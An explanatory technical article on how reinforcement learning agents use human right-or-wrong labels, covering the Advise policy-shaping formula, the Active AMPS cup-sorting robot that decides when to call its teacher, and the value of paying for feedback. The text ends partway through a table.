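# When a learning agent should ask a person for more feedback

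## How an agent learns from a person's right-or-wrong labels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A person can speed this up by watching the agent and telling it whether its last action was right or wrong. Giving these comments takes time, the comments sometimes contradict one another, and the person will not have commented on most of the situations the agent meets. An agent that can ask for more comments therefore needs a rule for when to ask. Any such rule starts from an estimate of how much the agent already knows from earlier comments, and a short formula gives this estimate for right-or-wrong comments.

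### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the agent observes its state, acts, moves to a new state and receives a reward. In a small version of Pac-Man, for example, the state is the position of Pac-Man, the position and heading of the ghost, and the food pellets still on the board. The actions are the four directions. The agent gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating all the food, and it loses 1 point for each time step and 500 for dying.

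An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a pellet worth 10 points now is worth 7.29 points if the agent reaches it three steps later. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after every step.

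An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never find out that another was better. In one common method, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/τ). A high "temperature" τ makes the choice nearly even, and a low one makes the agent nearly always pick the action with the highest estimate. In Bayesian Q-learning, the agent instead holds a probability distribution for each Q-value, draws samples from them, and chooses each action about as often as its sampled value is the highest.

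Exploration is slow when large rewards arrive only at the end. An agent playing Pac-Man may lose many games before its estimates reflect that a turn several steps earlier led into a dead end. A person watching can often see the mistake at once.

### What "right" and "wrong" mean to the agent

A label is one piece of feedback, such as "right" or "wrong" for an action taken in a state, and the teacher is the person who gives it. The agent can treat a label as a reward, adding points to the game's score for "right" and subtracting them for "wrong". According to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), researchers used feedback this way in 2001, and studies in 2008 and 2010 showed that an agent learns more efficiently if it instead uses feedback as information about its policy.

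*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats a label as evidence about whether the action was the right one in that state, and never adds it to the reward or the Q-values. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how many points a "right" is worth in a game where winning brings 500. The method also avoids the problem that an agent maximising its total reward may keep collecting praise if praise counts as reward. When labels were rare or mistaken, an agent that treated them as rewards could get stuck in a loop. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until the ghost approached.

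Evidence on how people teach mostly favours reading labels as comments on actions. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports experiments in which people trained a virtual animal, in one by judging isolated actions and in another by judging a learner over time. In both, the feedback fitted comments on actions better than rewards for the learner to maximise. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, contrasts the same two accounts. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) adds an argument about teachers' effort. If labels worked as rewards, a teacher would have to keep track of them so that the penalty for an error always outweighed the praise the agent later earned for repairing it, and few people would do that.

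*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reports work from 2017 showing that trainers tend to reward improvement over what the learner can currently do. They may then label the same action "right" for a beginner and "wrong" for a more skilled agent. COACH, a method from that work, therefore treats a label as a measure of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. Policy shaping assumes that each label refers to a fixed fact about the action, so old labels become outdated if teachers do shift their standards.

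### From labels to a probability

Suppose a teacher has given an action u "right" labels and v "wrong" labels in the same state. Let C be the teacher's reliability, the probability that any one label is correct, and suppose that the errors are independent of each other. If the action is good, the probability of this set of labels is

K × C^u × (1 − C)^v

where K is the number of orders in which the labels could have come. If the action is bad, "right" labels are the errors, and the probability is

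K × C^v × (1 − C)^u

Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the prior, which is the probability the agent gave to "good" or "bad" before seeing any labels. With an even prior of 0.5 each, the priors and K cancel, and the probability that the action is good is the first expression divided by the sum of the two. Dividing top and bottom by C^v × (1 − C)^v leaves only the difference u − v. This is the feedback difference, Δ(s,a), or Δ for short:

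Pr(action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Griffith and colleagues named the method Advise. Its results for three levels of reliability are as follows.

| Feedback difference Δ | C = 0.9 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.845 | 0.599 |

Each extra net "right" label multiplies the odds that an action is right by C / (1 − C), which is 9 for the most reliable teacher in the table and about 1.2 for the least. To be 90% sure of an action, the agent needs one net "right" label from the first teacher, three from the second and eleven from the third. At C = 0.5 the factor is 1, so labels carry no information.

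The even prior is a convenience. If one action in four is right, a prior of 0.25 would be more accurate, and a single "right" label at C = 0.9 would give the action a 0.75 probability of being right, instead of 0.9.

In a review of *Policy Shaping* published by the NeurIPS machine learning conference, one referee objected that combining labels into a count, Δ, already turns them into values, which the method was supposed to avoid. The researchers replied that Δ is only used to calculate a probability and never mixes with the values inside the learning algorithm. That seems right, and it is why nobody has to decide how many points a label is worth.

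The agent still has its own experience of the game. To combine the two, it multiplies the probability its own policy gives to each action by the probability from the labels, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Multiplying is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence that are conditionally independent. Here is an invented case with three actions and C = 0.9:

| Action | Own policy | Δ | Pr(good) | Product | Final policy |
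|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Up | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The two labels have changed the agent's most likely action from left to up. If the teacher had instead rejected each of the three actions once, every factor would be 0.1, and rescaling would make the final policy equal to the agent's own, as if the teacher had given no labels. To tell whether the teacher has approved of any action in a state, the agent therefore has to check Δ itself, as the sorting robot's method, Active AMPS, does.

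In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version, which assumes that exactly one action in each state is right. A "right" label for one action then counts against all the others, and the weight of an action becomes C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^S, where S is the sum of the feedback differences of the other actions. In the example above, this version raises "up" from 64% to 91%. The agent learns more from each label, but the assumption fails wherever two routes are equally good.

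### Tests with simulated and human teachers

Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher in their tests, a program standing in for a person, so that they could set its reliability C and the likelihood L that it would label an action. The games were Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road between moving cars, on a 4 × 4 grid. A person had marked the right action in every state beforehand. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers put a 10-point penalty on all but one, so that each state had only one right action, as they had assumed.

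Each method's score is its total reward over 300 games, scaled so that Bayesian Q-learning without a teacher scores 0. Advise was compared with three methods that first turn labels into rewards, the best of which was Action Biasing. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, against 0.58 for Action Biasing, and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.16. With labels for half the actions and C = 0.8, Advise scored higher than Action Biasing in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

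At C = 0.55, a label is hardly more reliable than a coin toss, but the formula limits the harm from wrong labels because each label moves the odds so little. Advise performed near or above the level of an agent without a teacher. Action Biasing's results depended on how many points the researchers assigned to each label. A setting of 1,000 had helped in Pac-Man at C = 0.8, but at C = 0.55 it made learning far worse than having no teacher, and the best setting was zero.

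This protection depends on the agent knowing C. When the true value was 0.8 but the researchers told the agent it was 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as with no teacher. Telling it 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can in general lead to a poor policy, especially when labels are scarce. This is because, under the formula, a single mistaken "wrong" label at C = 1 rules out a good action until another label cancels it.

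Cederborg and colleagues tested the method, with C set to 0.7, on labels from 26 people who judged recorded Pac-Man games. On one board, the average score during learning was 426 without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with human teachers. On a harder board, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. People did better because they approved of several ways to win, while the simulated teacher had only one winning policy and marked every departure from it as wrong. A simulated teacher that repeats one solution perfectly can therefore still give less useful labels than people do.

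### Why earlier feedback can leave the agent unsure

The agent did not ask for feedback in any of these experiments. The simulated teacher of Griffith and colleagues gave feedback at random times, and the human teachers had finished giving theirs before learning began. Before an agent can ask sensibly, it has to identify what kind of uncertainty it has, because more labels reduce some kinds more than others.

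When no one has labelled an action in a given state, Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.5. But a teacher's silence may still be informative. In a study by Cederborg and colleagues, teachers said nothing about 30% of the actions they watched, and the agent learned faster when it treated their silence as approval. However, the recorded actions were already better than random ones, so assuming approval for all of them would have helped anyway.

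Labels can also conflict. If a person labels the same action "right" three times and "wrong" three times, the probability of those labels is K × C³ × (1 − C)³ whether the action is good or bad, so the agent's estimate returns to 0.5 whatever the value of C. As long as C is known, the agent is then as unsure as it was with no labels. The next label will move its estimate to C or 1 − C, as a first label would, so asking is equally useful in both situations.

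A three-to-three split between "right" and "wrong" labels is equivalent to no labels only if the agent knows C, the probability that a label is correct. A teacher with C = 0.9 would produce such a split about 1.5% of the time, and a teacher with C = 0.6 about 28% of the time. So although the split gives no evidence about the action, it suggests that the teacher is less reliable than the agent had supposed and that another label from the same person will be worth less. Griffith and colleagues left estimating C during learning to future work. It matters more when there are several teachers, as in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on Advise.

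Labels from an unreliable teacher leave doubt even when they all agree. The formula assumes independent errors, but Cederborg and colleagues concede that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Five identical labels from that person are then much weaker evidence than the formula implies, and a sixth adds little. Some teachers are also inconsistent on purpose. A referee in the NeurIPS reviews gave the example of training a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for coming near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The researchers replied that the early labels would steer exploration and that the agent's own learning would take over once the labels stopped. That works if the environment supplies a reward to learn from, but without one the outdated approvals stay in Δ.

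Finally, the agent's labels may come from states other than the one it is in. In Pac-Man, moving the ghost by one cell creates a new state, for which the agent has no labels. "Left was right" may still hold there, or the ghost may now be on the left. To use the old label, the agent has to judge which states are alike, and it can be wrong about that even if the teacher never errs. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) replaces numeric labels with advice in ordinary language, which is expected to help the agent generalise over many states.

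### Choosing what to ask, and what it costs

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, aiming to reach a given level of performance with as few labels as possible. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the main idea as asking where an answer will quickly reduce epistemic uncertainty, the part of the agent's uncertainty that more data would remove. More data can't remove uncertainty due to chance, such as which way a ghost will go at a junction if it turns at random. Researchers find the removable part either by training several models and seeing where their predictions disagree, or by keeping a probability distribution over the possible models. Under the simplest rule, the agent then asks about the case with the most uncertain prediction. In Advise, it would ask about the actions at 0.5, which have either no labels or equal numbers of right and wrong labels. This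 is crude, since the agent may never return to such a state, or may already know from its own rewards what to do there. More refined rules also consider how typical a case is, or the value of information, meaning how much better the agent expects to do with an answer than without it.

The agent must weigh any such gain against the query cost, c, which is the burden of one request to the teacher, measured in the same units as reward. It covers the person's time, the interruption, and often the delay while the agent waits. Griffith and colleagues also ran a larger Frogger game, on a 6 × 6 grid with four cars, and counted 33,360 different states. At five seconds a label, a person would need about 46 hours to judge a single action in each of them. Choosing a value for c is hard because there is no standard way to convert a minute of someone's attention into points in a game, so many researchers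 instead set a query budget, a fixed limit on the number of requests. An agent with a query cost can keep asking as long as the answers are worth more than c, while an agent with a budget has to save some requests for states it has not met yet.

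## A sorting robot that calls its teacher back

A person who teaches a robot at home or at work usually has other things to do and can't watch every action. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) designed a robot that works alone most of the time and calls its teacher when it reaches a state where it knows of no approved action. The robot must take a minimum number of actions between requests, but there is no query cost or query budget. The method, Active AMPS for short, uses the Advise formula to combine labels with the robot's own learning. It builds on AMPS, an earlier method in which the teacher decides when to watch.

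### Exploring only while someone watches

*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes. If the robot keeps trying new ways to handle cups after the person leaves the kitchen, it may well leave broken glass all over the floor. Under AMPS, the robot therefore experiments while someone is watching and repeats approved actions while it is alone.

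The robot keeps two lists. One holds every state-action pair the teacher has seen, and the other holds the approved pairs, which have more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. When someone is watching, the robot decides at random before each action, with equal odds, whether to consider only actions the teacher has not yet seen in this state or only actions approved there. When no one is watching, it considers only approved actions. It then picks from the remaining actions as in ordinary policy shaping, or from all actions if none remain.

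The researchers tested AMPS on a simulated robot that pushes a cup across a table of 6 by 8 squares to a goal at the table's edge. The robot earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 125 for pushing the cup off the table, and lost 1 for every other move. The simulated teacher labelled nine in ten actions while it was "attentive" and none otherwise. The scores below are areas under the learning curve, which are nearly equal to the total reward over 100 episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task). Each score is an average of 100 runs.

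| Episodes watched | AMPS | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 7,024 | 4,878 |
| 50 of 100 | 6,854 | 5,441 |
| all 100 | 6,832 | 6,446 |

AMPS had its largest advantage when the teacher was mostly away, the case it was designed for. With more attention, ordinary policy shaping improved a great deal, but AMPS's score fell slightly. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues do not discuss this drop. A likely reason is that when the teacher is watching, an AMPS robot spends about half its turns on untried actions as long as any remain, and many of those actions lose points.

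A test with a physical robot was too small to support firm conclusions. Ten people had usable sessions, and each taught with only one of the two methods. AMPS scored higher on average, both in the laboratory and when the researchers continued the learning in simulation, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### The two conditions for a request

AMPS leaves the teacher to decide when to come back, and the teacher may choose badly. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe a teacher who labels the robot's work while it puts away four cups in a row, then turns to the sink and misses the robot's first attempt to put away a plate. The robot probably learned little from the label for the fourth cup, and it would have learned more from a label for the plate.

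With Active AMPS, the robot checks two conditions before it acts in a state s:

- at least t actions have passed since its last request, and
- no action a has a feedback difference Δ(s,a) of δ or more.

If both conditions hold, the robot calls the teacher and waits. It then acts as a watched AMPS robot would, using the same coin toss to choose between unseen and approved actions, and the teacher labels that action. If either condition fails, the robot acts alone and repeats an approved action if it has one.

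The researchers set δ to 1, so one net "right" label for any action ends the requests in that state. They set t to 2 in the simulation, so the robot could call the teacher before at most one action in three. They also suggest that t could grow over time, which would concentrate the requests early in learning.

The second condition covers several kinds of doubt. It holds when a state has no labels, when the labels for the best action are evenly split, and when the teacher has rejected everything tried so far in that state. A robot that checked only its final policy could miss the rejections, because they can cancel out in the policy.

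The condition leaves out the teacher's reliability and the robot's own experience, which both affect whether a label is worth having. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set C to 0.9, so the robot stops asking once it is 90% sure of an action. With a teacher whose reliability is 0.7, it would stop at 70%. A designer who wants the same confidence from a less reliable teacher has to raise δ by hand. And even if the robot has already learned from its rewards what to do in a state, it will still call its teacher there if no one has approved the action.

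### One pass through the task

The robot in these experiments sorts four cups, two of each colour, into two boxes. It can put a cup into either box, take a cup out, or "restart" to declare the cups sorted and end the episode. It loses 1 point for every placement or removal. Restarting earns it 100 points if the cups are sorted and loses it 10 if they are not, so the best episode is four correct placements and a restart, for 96 points. The simulated teacher approves of putting a cup in its own box, taking a cup out of the wrong box, and restarting when the cups are sorted. It rejects everything else and never makes a mistake.

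If cups of the same colour are interchangeable, there are 36 possible arrangements. For their study with people, the researchers gave the robot some training beforehand, which left it with an approved action in six of these arrangements. The trace below starts from those six approvals, with red and green cups and t = 2. The robot's choices at actions 3, 4 and 5 are invented.

| Action | Red box | Green box | Highest Δ | Call? | What the robot does |
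|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | empty | 1 | no | puts a green cup in the green box, as approved |
| 2 | empty | 1 green | 1 | no | puts a red cup in the red box, as approved |
| 3 | 1 red | 1 green | 0 | yes | tries an unseen action, the other red cup in the green box; the teacher labels it "wrong" |
| 4 | 1 red | 1 green, 1 red | 0 | no, too soon | takes the red cup out again |
| 5 | 1 red | 1 green | 0 | no, too soon | puts the red cup in the red box |
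| 6 | 2 red | 1 green | 1 | no | puts the last green cup in the green box, as approved |
| 7 | 2 red | 2 green | 1 | no | restarts, as approved |

The robot scores 94 points with one label. But the teacher was not there for action 5, and the robot's own success does not count as approval, so the arrangement with one cup in each box still has no approved action. The robot will call again the next time it reaches that arrangement. Once the teacher has approved one correct placement there, the robot will have an approved action at every step of this route and will sort the cups without calling.

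Action 3 could also have gone much worse. "Restart" may be among the actions the teacher hasn't seen in that state, and if the robot picks it, the episode ends at once and the robot loses 10 points and any chance of the 100.

### Ten times fewer labels in simulation

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues compared Active AMPS with three other methods over 100 episodes and averaged the results of 1,000 trials. Under AMPS Interval, the robot behaved as in AMPS, but the simulated teacher watched every third action. Under ordinary policy shaping, the teacher also labelled every third action. Q-learning had no teacher.

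| Method | Labelled actions | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Active AMPS | 18.7 | 8,880.6 |
| AMPS Interval | 184.7 | 7,999.7 |
| Policy shaping | 203.1 | 6,987.1 |
| Q-learning | 0 | 5,738.0 |

A perfect robot would score 96 in every episode, for an area of 9,504, and Active AMPS came within 7% of that. Its area was 11.0% larger than that of AMPS Interval, and it used 89.9% fewer labels. Each method ran 1,000 trials, so chance can't explain the differences.

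Nineteen labels can be enough for 36 arrangements because the robot asks only about those it encounters. Nine of the arrangements have no misplaced cup, and a robot that repeats approved actions rarely leaves those nine, so it soon runs out of unfamiliar ones. In one recorded training run, the robot called its teacher as often as the spacing allowed until action 21, then less and less often, and stopped at action 73.

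The paper's abstract gives the 11.0% and 89.9% as improvements over AMPS, but the simulation compared against AMPS Interval, whose teacher kept watching every third action to the end, long after the robot could sort the cups. The researchers note that a person would probably give less feedback. Much of the reduction in feedback therefore comes from leaving out labels that few teachers would have given.

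### Twelve people with words to copy

The study with people compared Active AMPS, AMPS Interval and AMPS on a physical robot. Twelve people aged 18 to 30, most with little experience of robots, each taught the robot in three rounds, one for each method. The researchers used all six possible orders of the methods equally often.

In each round, participants had about 15 minutes to divide between teaching the robot and copying a printed list of eight-letter words by hand. The copying desk faced away from the robot, but participants could glance round and hear the cups. The researchers told participants to balance the two tasks and said they would count the words. Under AMPS, participants went over to the robot whenever they liked, and after each action they pressed a button to stay or leave. Under the other two methods, the robot said "Please give me feedback" to call them over and later sent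 them back to their words. Participants wore a red jacket so that an overhead camera could detect when they were standing at the robot's table.

Most actions took the robot more than a minute, so each round lasted only twelve actions. In that time, a robot that knew nothing would have called its teacher equally often under Active AMPS and AMPS Interval. The researchers therefore trained the robot for 47 actions beforehand and started every round from that point. It was halfway between action 21, where the two methods had begun to differ in the recorded run, and action 73, where the robot had stopped calling under Active AMPS.

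| Average per round | Active AMPS | AMPS Interval | AMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled actions | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.83 |
| Words copied | 136 | 120 | 77 |
| Annoyance (1 to 4) | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.83 |

Participants labelled 48.5% fewer actions under Active AMPS than under AMPS, and copied 77.5% more words. These differences were statistically significant, as were the smaller ones between Active AMPS and AMPS Interval.

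Most of the gain over AMPS came from letting the robot decide when the person should come over. AMPS Interval called the person on a fixed schedule, without checking what the robot had learned, and participants copied 43 more words than under AMPS. Checking for an approved action added another 16 words. The benefit of this check also depends on how much training the robot has had beforehand. Active AMPS would have saved no requests if the rounds had started much earlier in the robot's learning, and it might have saved all four if they had started after action 73.

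The researchers did not calculate a query cost, but these figures give a rough one, in copied words instead of points. Participants copied 16 more words with one fewer label when comparing Active AMPS with AMPS Interval, and about 24 more per fewer label when comparing AMPS Interval with AMPS. Each label therefore meant about 20 fewer words copied, including the effect of walking to the robot and watching it for a minute or so. Three participants asked for an easier way to do both jobs, such as giving feedback from the copying desk, which would have lowered the query cost without changing the rule for requests.

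Annoyance did not differ significantly between the methods. The scores were low throughout, so a difference would be hard to detect with twelve people. The researchers suggest that one might appear when people teach a robot for longer. Participants also saw no significant difference in how well or how quickly the robot learned.

The researchers also continued each robot's learning in simulation for ten more episodes without labels. The areas under the curves were 761.8 for Active AMPS, 761.0 for AMPS Interval and 761.4 for AMPS. These numbers are consistent with the abstract's claim that Active AMPS saved people's time "without decreasing performance". But all three robots had the same training beforehand and then took only twelve more actions, so a robot that nobody taught during the session might also have scored 761. The researchers did not test this, as the robot received labels in every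 round.

### Fewer labels or better-chosen ones

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. From three of these, including the Active AMPS study, they concluded that performance depends less on the amount of human input than on when during learning it comes. The Active AMPS experiments do not establish this, because the method differs from the methods it was compared with in the number of labels, their timing and how much the robot explores.

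Kessler Faulkner and colleagues did not test two robots that are needed to find out whether the choice of moments matters. The first would receive about 19 labels at random moments. The second would ask at every third action until it had 19 labels and then stop, which is a needed comparison because Active AMPS makes most of its requests early. If the second robot did as well as Active AMPS, checking Δ would be unnecessary in this task.

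Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, show how much such a control can change the interpretation. They simulated delivery robots in a hospital, using 33,079 recorded transport requests. Staff have to load the robot and receive the item, so a dispatcher must decide which deliveries are worth their time. A dispatcher that forecast the staff's work caused less delay than one that ignored it, by 0.163 minutes per request, with urgent requests counting four times. Siwek and Świetlicka then sent robots out at random, matching the number of deliveries each dispatcher had made. By this test, almost the whole benefit came from sending fewer robots. But when they adjusted the dispatcher that ignored staff to send as many robots as the other, it still did worse by 0.090 minutes, because it sent robots on urgent deliveries while the people they needed were busy. Together,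 the two controls show that the number of robot deliveries and the choice of which to make both mattered.

In the cup-sorting simulation, Active AMPS scored higher than AMPS Interval with a tenth of the labels. This is odd if labels only provide information, since the simulated teacher was never wrong. The likely explanation is exploration. Calling the teacher also turns on the coin toss that can make the robot try something new, so the robot had about 185 turns on which it might explore under AMPS Interval and about 19 under Active AMPS.

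The published averages allow a rough check that is not in the paper. If the AMPS Interval teacher labelled every third action, 184.7 labels correspond to about 554 actions. One hundred of these were restarts, because every episode ends with one, and the robot lost a point for each of the other 454. With 100 correct restarts, it would have scored about 9,550, but it scored about 8,000. A premature restart loses 110 points (the 100 for a correct restart plus a penalty of 10), so the robot must have made about 14 of them. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues don't report the total number of actions for Active AMPS. However, 100 successful episodes take at least 400 placements, so given its score, the robot made at most seven premature restarts with this method. That is at least seven fewer than with AMPS Interval, which accounts for most of the 881-point difference between the two methods.

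Active AMPS may have avoided those restarts either by choosing its questions well or simply by exploring less. Under AMPS Interval, the robot keeps exploring on watched turns even in states where it already has an approved action. Once it has shown the teacher every other action in a state, only "restart" is left on the unseen list, and the robot must take it whenever the coin comes up heads, however low its own estimate for that action. Active AMPS stops calling the teacher, and so stops exploring, as soon as one action has approval.

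But a robot working alone can also restart too early in a state where it has no approved action to repeat. Active AMPS can call for help in such a state as soon as the spacing allows, while a teacher on a fixed schedule is present on only about one visit in three. This benefit does come from choosing the moment well. The averages can't show how much each effect contributed. Testing a version of AMPS Interval without the coin toss, in which the teacher labels whatever the robot would have done, would help to separate the effects.

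Exploring under supervision is still useful up to a point. AMPS Interval beat ordinary policy shaping by about 1,000 points with slightly fewer labels, so exploring while watched and repeating approved actions while alone seem to help on balance. The drawback is that the robot keeps exploring after it already knows a good action.

### When an approval is wrong or doesn't carry over

The simulated teacher made no mistakes, so the simulation did not test how well the request rule works when some labels are wrong. If labels are correct 90% of the time, as the robot assumes, about two in every 19 will be wrong.

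A mistaken "wrong" label does little damage, because the good action stays unapproved and the robot asks again later. A mistaken "right" label for a bad action is much more serious, because it raises Δ to 1 and ends the requests in that state. From then on, the robot acts there without the teacher and takes only approved actions. If the bad action is the only approved one, the robot will repeat it every time. Its Q-values may show that the action loses points, but they only help it choose among approved actions. Suppose a tired teacher approves a restart while the boxes are still empty. Every later episode would end at its first action with a loss of 10 points, unless the teacher noticed and stepped in without being called. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their rule.

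Raising δ to 2 would make such an error much less likely, because a person would have to err twice in a row on the same action, but the robot would have to make at least one more request in each state. Whether a second approval is worth the extra requests depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the rule leaves out. The robot could also check labels against its rewards, as *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) proposed.

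The rule also treats each state separately, so an approval no longer counts once a single cup has moved. This hardly matters with 36 arrangements. But in a task where most states are new, nearly every state would meet the condition for a request, and Active AMPS would call the teacher about as often as the spacing allows, as AMPS Interval does.

Sarraf and Short (2024), in *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping*, tried to carry approvals over to new states. In one version, the robot favoured actions that had earned approval in other states, and in another it considered only states with similar features. Both versions beat AMPS at pushing a simulated cup across a 7 by 7 grid, but the evidence is weak. There were only 15 runs, and Sarraf and Short write that they did not implement the part of AMPS that restricts an unwatched robot to approved actions, so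 they may have compared their versions with a weakened AMPS. Their robots also did not call anyone, so the study does not show how many requests the idea would save.

### Calling someone who is busy

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues assume that the teacher comes when called. In the study with people, the robot stood still until the camera detected a red jacket, and participants were told to follow its requests. A robot in a kitchen might wait for an hour. It could stop waiting after a while and continue alone, but it would then have to act in the kind of state where it has no approved action.

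People with a second task do not always respond usefully to a robot's call. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked pictures of objects it had found. They helped by setting points for the robot to drive to, and did not label its actions. In one session, the robot sent an alert whenever it had stopped moving or making progress for some seconds. In another, it used a policy learned from earlier missions and called mainly when it was unlikely to get further alone and help was likely to work. With the learned policy, it sent 10.7 alerts on average instead of 17.0 and explored 678 square metres instead of 596, and the participants reported a lower workload. Still, only 63% of these alerts led to a person stepping in and the robot then making progress, compared with 47% of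 the simpler alerts. Active AMPS does not estimate whether a person will answer a call or how much the answer will help.

It protects the teacher only through the spacing t, which is measured in robot actions. In the study, two actions took more than two minutes, long enough to copy a good number of words. At the same setting, a robot that took one action a second would leave its teacher two seconds between calls. A designer would therefore have to choose t to suit the robot's speed, or measure the spacing in minutes.

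Even after a long interval, an interruption can come at a bad moment. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment in which people working at a computer took longer, made more errors and felt more anxious when a system interrupted them in the middle of a task than when it waited for a natural break. Copying a list of words has a natural break after every word, so the study of Active AMPS may have understated how much an interruption disrupts someone doing more demanding work.

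The hospital simulation suggests that a robot may even tend to call at bad moments if its rule is based only on the robot's task. Under the dispatcher that forecast the staff's work, 46% of robot deliveries began when no transporter (a member of staff who carries items) was free, compared with 18% when robots went out at random. Siwek and Świetlicka then added a condition that a robot could set out only if someone was free to help it. This halved the number of calls to staff and reduced delays by a further 0.086 minutes per request, mostly because fewer robots went out. Active AMPS could use a similar third condition, that the teacher appears to be free. Its designers proposed extending the method to several robots that agree on which one the teacher should watch. The same problem arises when language-model agents share one person.

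## Agents that pay to see a reward

The sorting robot's rule leaves out the query cost c, so the robot may ask its teacher about a state it will rarely see again. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, show why the cost matters with a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments, where doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't tell when another evaluation stops being worth £5,000, because its problem doesn't include a price for observing a reward.

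### Rewards that count even when unseen

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, adds this price. At every step, the agent chooses an action and whether to pay c to see the reward. It collects the reward either way, but if it doesn't pay, it never finds out how large the reward was.

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, which has no states, only K actions ("arms") with fixed but unknown average rewards. The agent makes n choices and knows n in advance. Its regret is how much it falls short of an agent that took the best arm every time and never paid:

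Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + c × Q_t) ], summed over the rounds t = 1 to n

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, R_t is the reward in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent paid in that round and 0 if not. With c = 0, this is an ordinary bandit problem. If c is very large, the agent should pay rarely or never, so it has to pick an arm on little evidence.

Krueger and colleagues assume that the answer comes immediately and that the agent can ask only about the action it has just taken. They point out that keeping a person on call for this is itself expensive, so c might have to vary with the situation.

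### What one more label is worth

An invented example shows how to calculate the value of information. In one state, an action gives 1 point if it is good and 0 if it is not, while the alternative always gives 0.6. The agent can't see these points, but it can buy "right" or "wrong" labels for the action at c = 1 from a teacher with reliability C = 0.9. It starts with even odds that the action is good and updates them with the Advise formula.

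At a tie, with Δ = 0, the agent believes that the action is good with probability 0.5, so it takes the alternative and gets 0.6. If it buys a label, the answer is "right" half the time. In that case its belief rises to 0.9 and it switches to the action, which is now worth 0.9 on average. Otherwise its belief falls to 0.1 and it stays with the alternative. Its average reward is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, a gain of 0.15 on every later visit. The label is worth buying if the agent will come back at least seven times.

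After one "right" label, the belief is 0.9. A second label has an 82% chance of being "right", which would not change the agent's choice. In the other 18% of cases, the belief drops back to 0.5 and the agent switches to the alternative, which gives a reward of 0.6 instead of an expected 0.5. The expected gain is 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 per visit, so by this calculation the second label is worth requesting if there are at least 56 visits.

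After one "wrong" label, the belief is 0.1. Another label could at best bring it back to 0.5, and the agent would still take the alternative. Since no single label can change its choice, an agent that looks only one label ahead values the next label at zero and never asks again, even if it will visit the state a million times.

Two "right" labels in a row would change the choice, though. They have a probability of 0.09 and would raise the belief to 0.9, for an expected gain of 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.027 per visit before costs. The agent needs the second label only if the first is "right", so the plan costs 1.18 points on average and is worthwhile if there are at least 44 visits.

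Looking only one label ahead also makes the threshold too high after a "right" label. If the next label is "wrong", the agent is back at a tie, where another label is quite valuable. A plan that includes this extra label gains 0.045 per visit, again for 1.18 points.

| Labels so far | Belief | Gain per visit from one more label | Asks from, looking one label ahead | Asks from, looking two labels ahead |
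|---|---|---|---|---|
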